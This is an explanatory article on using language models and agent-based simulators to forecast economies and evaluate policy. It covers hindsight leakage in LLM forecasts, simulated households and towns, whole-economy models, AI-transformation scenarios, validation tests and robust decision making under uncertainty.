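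Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. The models were Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025. Every model failed for every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic, the episodes a researcher would most want to use as a test of unfamiliar conditions.

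The models' explanations did not always reveal the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a sensible argument for a recession in 2008 without mentioning any forbidden event. Its forecasts looked suspicious only when compared with the fake-date forecasts, in which the same statistics led to a different conclusion.

A second test allows all knowledge up to the stated date and checks for a subtler problem. A model can contain detailed information about 2008, including speeches and policy measures, but nothing comparable about a date after its training. Its accuracy on 2008 would then overstate its accuracy on the future, even without any hindsight. All three models failed this test too, but because they had already failed the first, the result doesn't show which of the two problems was responsible.

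A model can fail this test without using hindsight, because it might react to the date 2030 itself or treat the stated date as the limit of its knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev checked the first possibility by switching between future dates, and the forecasts usually changed much less. Passing is also weak evidence that a model didn't use hindsight, since hindsight could affect both versions equally. Newer models might do better, but the test is easy enough that anyone who reports accuracy on past events could run it.

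The test used direct forecasts of the economy, but simulated households built from the same models could have the same problem. In *Empowering Economic Simulation through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, Chen and Chen (2026) regard a model's information about 1929 and 2008 as an advantage, because memories of past crises also make real people cautious. Their simulator, which used the very old model GPT-3.5, identified 71 percent of the turning points in yearly economic cycles, compared with 46 percent for agents with simple rules. If the training text described those cycles, memorization may explain some of the difference.

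### Experiments with unpublished results

Researchers can avoid leakage by testing a model on results that were unpublished when its training ended. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in each version of an experiment, then compared the simulated answers across versions to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies that were still unpublished at the model's training cutoff. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported an overall correlation of 0.85.

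GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

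The best evidence on current models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models economists' registered study plans and asked them to predict the effects. GPT-6 Astra predicted 862 effects from 21 papers released after its training cutoff. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a rule that always guesses the average effect in the other papers. Its average squared error was 39 percent lower than the rule's. The six models also gave ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results, and for five of the models, the ranges contained 75 to 83 percent.

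So current models can predict a good deal about responses they have no results for. But Vivalt asked them to predict each effect directly, without simulating people, so the results support using language models to make forecasts more than using them to simulate households. Nearly all the studies were also randomised trials, which don't measure economy-wide effects.

Tests on policies that governments adopted after a model's training cutoff appear to be rare. Vivalt's sample includes two studies of real policies, one on school phone bans and one on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. They are among three papers that together supply only 53 of the sample's 1,459 questions. The results came out after the cutoff, but the governments may have adopted the policies before it.

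Huang and colleagues also compared their models' accuracy on survey data released before and after mid-February 2026. Accuracy was no lower on the later data, which suggests that leakage had not inflated the earlier scores much. The result is weaker evidence about how the models would perform under new policies, because households in the later data lived in much the same economy.

They also trained two models on ordinary household behaviour and then tested them on the policy tasks. Before training, the smaller model's error was 43 percent higher than that of a forecast that nobody would respond to the policy. Training, together with averaging 16 predictions, cut this to 13 percent higher, so assuming no response would still have been more accurate. The larger model became less accurate on numerical policy tasks after the training.

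### A town where money stops moving

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, tested what happens when simulated people trade with one another. They modelled a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents that mostly ran on Qwen3.8-27B. The agents worked, shopped, set prices and paid wages, and the program tracked every rupee.

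In one experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Nearly 13 simulated days later, they still held 96.7 percent of the money. The share they spent was 3.3 percent by one measure and 4.0 percent by another, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues compare this with a typical range of 20 to 50 percent for people.

The comparison overstates the gap between the agents and people, because estimates for people usually cover about three months or longer. At the same pace, the agents would have spent 23 to 28 percent in three months, which is within the human range. But real people often spend fastest soon after the money arrives, so the agents probably still spent too little.

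The businesses' failure to adjust prices is harder to excuse. When Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level. Wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3 percent, and businesses changed the prices of only about 0.3 percent of their menu items. The agents could change prices, but did so in only about 18 of some 28,000 actions. If they were equally passive when their costs rose, a simulated tariff would have almost no effect on shop prices.

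Replacing the language model with an older one, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. The results also depended on the length of the run. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the initial one, but in a single run of 26 weeks the correlation fell to 0.75. A researcher who stopped after two weeks could have wrongly concluded that the town's wealth ranking was almost fixed.

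On the survey question about extra income, language models predicted much more spending than households reported, but the agents in the town seem to have spent too little. A modeller therefore can't correct both errors by scaling all simulated spending up or down.

### The dispute over validation

Researchers disagree about what such simulations are good for. Larooij and Törnberg, two critics, accept that language models can make simulated people more realistic. Ye and colleagues summarise them as arguing that the models also add new sources of uncertainty, such as cultural biases, random variation and behaviour that nobody can explain. Regmi and colleagues report that the two critics see validation as the main weakness of the approach.

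Ye and colleagues add that a realistic result should also hold up under reasonable changes to the agents' profiles, their memory, how they interact and the language model. They would ask for modest checks when a simulation is only used to suggest an idea, stronger ones when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is used to evaluate a policy.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a related objection in its title. Suppose that 40 percent of real people support a tax, and that reading an argument for it raises support to 45 percent. A simulated population might also start at 40 percent but rise to 60 percent after reading the same argument. The simulation would match the real starting level but predict an effect of 20 points instead of 5.

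Others defend a more limited use. Chen and colleagues' AgentEconomist helps a researcher turn a hunch into a precise hypothesis and test it in a simulated economy. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and suggest using it to screen hypotheses before testing them on people (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Simulations with AI* project aims to help people consider more scenarios, without replacing their judgement. It checks its simulations against experts, live data and past outcomes, though the check against past outcomes is vulnerable to the leakage that Eliseev and Seleznev found.

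Using simulated people to rank hypotheses for testing is easier to defend, because a later experiment can expose a bad hypothesis. The main drawback is that researchers may never test a good idea that the simulation ranked low. A government that relied on simulated people to choose a national tariff would have no later experiment to expose a bad choice.

The audits that Ye and colleagues propose would catch results that depend on incidental wording, but they can't show that a stable result is correct. On the question about a permanent rise in income, swapping one of the three leading models for another would have barely changed the answer. Only the survey of real households showed that people answered differently from the models.

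## What a whole-economy simulator could and could not tell a policymaker

Current projects to simulate a whole economy differ greatly in how much of the economy they represent, and even more in how thoroughly anyone has checked them.

### Every company in the world

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who directs the complexity economics programme at INET Oxford, wants to build a simulator in which a separate software agent represents each of the world's companies. INET Oxford describes the simulated companies as making realistic decisions and changing them as the economy changes. A Guardian profile, reposted on e-mc2.gr as *Economics has failed on the climate crisis* (2026), reports a price of \$100 million and a target of five to ten years. The 2008 financial crash cost about \$10 trillion, so a model that helped governments avoid 1 percent of such a loss would save a thousand times its cost.

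Farmer's team has started with a model of the energy sector, still in development, that covers 30,000 companies and their 160,000 oil rigs, power stations and other assets. It uses 25 years of data about how the companies ran those assets. The team's model of the rest of the economy is much coarser. In the version by Wiese and colleagues, each simulated firm or household stands for 1,000 real ones. Simulating individual companies requires records of who supplies whom. Farmer notes in *Quantitative agent-based models* (2025) that only some countries have these records, as a by-product of value added tax.

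The best argument for a whole-economy simulator is Farmer's comparison with climate models in *Collective Awareness* (Farmer and Ross, 2018). A climate model simulates the weather for a long time under conditions that differ from today's, such as more carbon dioxide in the air. Its builders don't need past examples of that atmosphere, because they know how air and water behave. Similarly, a simulator built from the decisions of firms and households could run under conditions that no economy has been in.

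Farmer's forecast for the pandemic shows that this can work. On 8 May 2020 his team predicted that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower, and the actual figure was 22.1 percent. The team had no earlier pandemic to fit a model to, so it used a database of working conditions to estimate which workers could not do their jobs, and an old US government study of a flu epidemic to estimate which purchases people would stop making. Industry experts listed the inputs that each industry could not go two months without. A steelmaker, for example, needs iron and energy but can manage without restaurants or management consultants. In the model, an industry cut production when it ran short of workers, customers or essential inputs, and the shortages then spread to other industries.

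This was a real and very good forecast of something new. But the lockdown had already begun, so the team knew the policy and only had to predict its consequences over a few months. Farmer also remarks that "there are no agents making decisions" in this model. The forecast depended almost entirely on the production recipes and the stocks of inputs. Steel needs iron under any government, but a company's rule for when to build a power station is much less dependable, and the energy model consists largely of such rules.

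An earlier model of the Washington housing market did simulate decisions, for up to 100,000 households. The researchers set its parameters from data on household budgets and house sales, without using the price history they wanted to reproduce. Given the actual lending standards and interest rates, the model roughly matched the boom and bust between 1997 and 2010. When the researchers kept lending standards at their 1997 level, the bubble almost disappeared. This result is useful to a policymaker, but nobody can check it. The simulated buyers expected recent price rises to continue, and real buyers might have thought differently if they had known that loans would stay hard to get.

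### Letting the companies adapt

Farmer accepts that the Lucas critique can apply to fixed rules, although some rules, such as buying whatever looks cheap, may still hold under most policy changes. For the others, the proposed remedy is to train the agents with a learning algorithm under the old policy, train them again under the new one, and assume that they switch from the first behaviour to the second when the policy changes.

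In the earlier example, a government raised inflation from 2 to 6 percent, and unemployment fell to 3 percent, then gradually returned to 5 as people revised their expectations. If a simulator's agents followed fixed rules, they would keep expecting 2 percent inflation, and the simulator would predict 3 percent unemployment permanently. If the agents were fully retrained, they would expect 6 percent inflation from the first day, and the simulator would predict 5 percent unemployment immediately. The first prediction is right for the first year and the second for the long run, but neither is right for the years between, which are the ones most governments care about.

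To get those years right, the modeller needs to know how fast people learn. A simulated company can practise living under a carbon tax thousands of times before its behaviour counts towards the results, but a real one goes through it once. Farmer acknowledges that it is still an open problem which of the many possible learning algorithms resemble the way real people learn. Past changes of regime could help modellers choose between them, but there are few. *ADAGE* (2025), which presents a general framework for simulated agents that adapt to their environment, says only that such adaptation helps to mitigate the critique. In the Guardian profile, Farmer says that the approach has worked in very simple settings and calls the harder ones a "frontier problem".

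Adding more companies would also not make up for a missing mechanism. In 2006, economists at the New York Fed used the Federal Reserve's main model to estimate the effect of a 20 percent fall in house prices. According to Farmer, the estimate was too mild by a factor of twenty because the model had no banks that could fail. A model that included every company on Earth but no failing banks could have produced the same error. The economist Don Ross, replying to Farmer, expects the next crisis to come from financial markets too, and doubts that masses of data on what companies invest and produce would do much to help predict it.

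Farmer mentions a similar gap in the Oxford model. It has no long-term government bond, so nobody in it pays for the government's borrowing. The team plans to fix this. For now, the model can forecast growth about as well as its rivals, but it would be a bad guide to the cost of a deficit. Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed Farmer's book, thinks agent-based models are promising but still far from reliable enough for policymakers to rely on.

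### Households learned from surveys

The Economic World Model, which Mi and colleagues published in November 2026, is a working simulator of the US economy. It contains many different households, one firm that stands for all producers, a bank and a government. Neural networks trained on survey records from 2014 to 2018 set how much each household spends and works. The rest of the model follows economic theory, with some parameters fitted to national figures for 2015 to 2019. The version they describe has no foreign trade, so a policymaker could not use it to study tariffs.

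The main result for households is that simulated and actual spending in 2020–24 overlapped by 94.9 percent. To calculate this, the researchers sort households into spending ranges $B$ and add up the smaller of the two shares in each range:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_B \min\{\hat\mu(B),\, \mu(B)\},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the simulated share and $\mu$ the actual one. If 30 percent of real households spend little, 50 percent a middling amount and 20 percent a lot, and the simulated shares are 33, 48 and 19 percent, the overlap is $30 + 48 + 19 = 97$ percent. It would still be 97 percent if the simulator had mixed up which households spend a lot.

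The networks also start from what each household spent at an earlier interview and predict only the change. Most households' spending doesn't change enormously between interviews, so predicting no change for every household might score well too.

A policy simulation depends on predicting how households' spending and working hours change, and the networks did this poorly. For changes in spending, their typical error was 88 percent as large as the error from guessing the average change for every household. For changes in working hours, it was 94 percent as large. When a household's income fell, the median simulated cut in spending was more than twice the real one. The networks also produced far too few people who don't work.

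The simulator's one-year forecasts for the whole economy in 2024 came within 0.8 percent of the actual figures, but the test was easy. US output grew by a little under 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, so a forecast that repeated 2023's growth rate would also have come very close. In a longer test, the simulator started in 2014 and ran forward without corrections. The levels it predicted for 2020–24 were mostly closer to the actual figures than those from a 1999 model by the economist Mark Gertler, which follows workers and retirees through life. But its errors for output growth were no smaller (2.71 percentage points against 2.66), and neither model produced the slump of 2020.

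Mi and colleagues then represented the pandemic by cutting everyone's working hours in the simulator by 8 percent in 2020. Output, consumption and wages moved in the right directions. In 2021, with the restriction removed, output grew by 5.2 percent in the simulator and 6.1 percent in reality, but consumption grew by only 3.1 percent in the simulator, compared with 8.5 percent in reality. The simulator did fairly well once the shock was included, but the researchers chose the size of the cut, and part of any rebound follows automatically from removing it.

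Mi and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the government had borrowed heavily early on, raising its debt from 101 percent of GDP in 2014 to 180 percent in 2018. Output rose by 0.1 percent in the Economic World Model and fell by 0.5 percent in Gertler's model. They say their comparison cannot show which result is correct. A finance minister who used only one of the models would not know that they disagree on whether the borrowing raises or lowers output.

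A language model proposed tax policies, tried them out in the simulator and picked the best. In a simulation with a pandemic, GDP by 2025 was 10.29 percent higher than when the language model chose taxes without trying them (8.89 percent higher without a pandemic). The same simulator was used to choose and score the taxes, so the gain shows that the search worked, but it also includes any errors the search exploited. Most of the gain came from people working more, with total hours 15 percent higher, and the networks' predictions were least accurate for the response of working hours.

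### An economy changed by AI

In the third project, by the AI company Anthropic, the new condition is AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. Readers can enter their own assumptions in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which also explains the method.

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI may leave a task unchanged, help a person do it, or do it without a person. It may also create new tasks. The user supplies five assumptions: which tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it does by itself, how much it raises productivity, and how long displaced workers take to find a new occupation. The model uses these to calculate GDP, wages and unemployment.

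In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030. Knowledge workers are 62 percent of the workforce, so if they do a proportionate share of all tasks, AI can do about 31 percent of the economy's work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in this scenario AI is used for 12 percent of tasks, about two-fifths of the tasks it could do. The productivity assumption determines how much extra output those tasks produce. The tasks that AI does alone determine how many people must change occupation, and the last assumption determines how many of them are out of work at any one time.

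| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | hardly changed | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

From the first scenario to the last, the share of tasks grows about eightfold and the GDP gain about twentyfold. The GDP gain grows more because the other assumptions also become more extreme. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

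Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ for the same reason. In a policy paper, Anthropic contrasts Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of modest growth with scenarios by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, from the same year, in which output doubles but wages collapse. Acemoglu's central calculation is a multiplication. If AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks over ten years and cuts their cost by 14.4 percent on average, productivity rises by

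$$0.046 \times 0.144 = 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7 percent. If AI did a third of all work at a quarter of the cost, the same resources would produce a third more. Data on today's economy can't settle which pair of numbers will be right in 2030.

Models also differ in what they assume about the remaining tasks. If some work always needs people, that work becomes the bottleneck and its wages can rise with output. If machines can eventually do everything, wages can fall even as output grows rapidly. If AI speeds up research, growth accelerates. Several of the economists who reviewed Anthropic's model thought it might underestimate this acceleration. Others doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink, and reviewers called the extreme scenario a thought experiment.

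In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed almost 11,000 Americans, and the typical answers implied a GDP gain of 10 percent. That shows what people expect, but it provides very little evidence about the economy.

The model leaves out business cycles, financial crises, the demand created by building data centres, and government policy. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying that very fast growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", such as providing much more money to support displaced workers. That is plausible, but the model can't be used to compare those options. It is most useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who expects AI to do a third of all work by 2030 and expects unemployment to stay at 4 percent must also believe that displaced workers will find new occupations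 very quickly.

### How far is the question from experience?

The table sorts policy questions by how much of the answer past experience could supply.

| Question | Example | What could support an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat | Another one-off tax rebate | Measured effects of earlier rebates, adjusted for who gets the money |
| A modest change | Interest rates a quarter of a point higher | Estimated responses to past changes of similar size and duration |
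| A much larger dose | An average tariff of 20 percent | Products or countries that already faced high tariffs, and a tested assumption about the shape of the curve |
| A new instrument | A first legal limit on mortgages relative to income | The behaviour of people whom banks refused large loans for other reasons, or a trial |
| A transformed economy | Support for displaced workers when AI does a third of all work | Evidence on single steps, such as how long people take to change occupation |

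A government hardly needs a whole-economy simulator for a repeat of what has happened before. Simulators can add the most for the cases in the middle of the table, where researchers have measured some of the responses separately but still need to combine them. A later version of the Washington housing model helped the Bank of England with this kind of question about mortgage rules. For cases in the last row, a simulator can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but a single forecast would be no better than those assumptions.

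The same policy can belong in different rows for different outcomes. Experience from 2018–19 was a good guide to how much of the 2025 tariffs US importers would pay, but a bad guide to how the dollar and jobs would respond. A simulator's builders should therefore grade each output separately.

A simulator can answer some questions with almost no evidence about how people behave. For example, a 20 percent tariff on \$3 trillion of imports can't raise more than \$600 billion a year unless imports grow. If the simulator's accounting is correct, its results will stay within such limits even in new economic conditions, and the limits are sometimes enough to rule out a bad plan.

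A government can also shorten the extrapolation by changing a policy in steps. If it first raises the average tariff to 7 percent and measures the response, the extrapolation to 20 percent starts from better data. But firms that know about the planned rise to 20 percent will respond to that too, so the measured response won't be to the 7 percent tariff alone.

### Tests to pass before anyone relies on the answer

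A tester should withhold a whole regime from the fitting data, such as the years after the Federal Reserve began tightening to fight inflation in 1979, and check whether the simulator can predict what happened from the new policy alone. The survey networks in the Economic World Model had a similar test, since their training data ended before the pandemic. But builders know the history they are leaving out and may design the model with it in mind. If the agents are language models, their training data includes that history too.

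There are also few regimes to withhold. Suppose a simulator passes all five tests that a country's history allows. A simulator that fails 45 percent of the time would still pass five independent tests in a row with a probability of

$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05 .$$

So five passes rule out only failure rates above 45 percent, at the usual 5 percent level. That is some evidence of reliability, but much less than people expect for a bridge.

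Registering predictions before the policy starts prevents the builders from using hindsight. They would deposit the frozen program with an outside body, along with the policy they assume, the predicted effects and a range for each. Once the results are in, the outside body can rerun the program with the actual policy and outside events to separate errors caused by wrong inputs from errors in the simulated responses. The Bank of England did this with energy prices. Over many policies, ranges meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes should contain about 80 percent.

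**Report the distance from the data.** Every answer should come with a measure of how unusual the simulated conditions are. Checking one variable at a time isn't enough, because familiar values can form an unfamiliar combination. A standard measure that allows for this is

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ is the simulated state, $\mu$ the past average and $\Sigma$ describes how the variables vary together. Suppose output growth and employment growth have a correlation of 0.9. A quarter in which both are one standard deviation below average has a distance of 1.0. If output is one below and employment one above, the distance is 4.5, although each figure on its own is ordinary. Britain's furlough scheme pushed the economy in that direction. The builders should calculate the distance along the whole simulated path as well as at the start, since a policy can begin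 in familiar territory and leave it. A small distance doesn't guarantee that people will respond as they used to.

**A simulator should be compared with simple rules.** For forecasts, these should at least include assuming no change and assuming a repeat of last year's growth. For policy effects, they should at least include assuming no effect and assuming the same effect per unit as last time. A simulator with millions of agents is not yet worth its expense for a particular question if it can't beat these rules on a regime withheld from fitting, even if it does well on other questions.

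### Choosing a policy without a single forecast

A simulator shouldn't give a single answer if versions that fit the past equally well rank the policies differently, if the question lies far from the data, or if the simulator failed on the most similar regime. Some supporters of large agent-based models never wanted single answers. They wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Old economic models couldn't predict the recession. Time for new ones* that such models are not meant to predict exactly where the economy will be in six months.

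Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for choosing a policy under these conditions. The analyst runs each policy in many plausible futures, looks for the conditions in which it does badly, and tries to improve it. Analysts often measure a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

Suppose a government is deciding how to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. The table uses the names of Anthropic's scenarios, but the figures are invented. Each figure is a yearly cost in billions of dollars, including the harm to workers who get no help, with regret in brackets.

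| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new programme | 0 (0) | 40 (10) | 300 (220) | 220 |
| Large permanent programme | 60 (60) | 50 (20) | 80 (0) | 60 |
| Programme that grows with unemployment | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 110 (30) | 30 |

A government sure of the modest scenario would do nothing, and one sure of the extreme scenario would build the large programme. The programme that grows with unemployment is the best option in only one scenario, but it is never more than 30 worse than the best option.

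Largest regret is a crude criterion, because one absurd scenario can decide the result. The analyst can instead ask how likely the extreme scenario would have to be for the choice to change. In this example, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost only if the extreme scenario's probability is below 5 percent, and the large programme can have the lowest only if it is above 40 percent. Between 5 and 40 percent, the flexible programme is best whatever the odds of the other two scenarios, so economists who disagree a great deal about AI could still agree on it.

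The next step is to look for ways the flexible programme could fail. If slow administration raised its cost in the extreme scenario from 110 to more than 140, its largest regret would exceed 60 and the permanent programme would look safer. So the government should find out how fast its benefit offices can expand, which is much easier to determine than how capable AI will be in 2030.

The method can't protect against a future missing from the table. In all three scenarios here, serious harm to workers comes with high unemployment. If displaced knowledge workers quickly took worse-paid jobs, unemployment would stay low, so the flexible programme would never grow. An analyst who thought of that case could tie the programme to wages as well.
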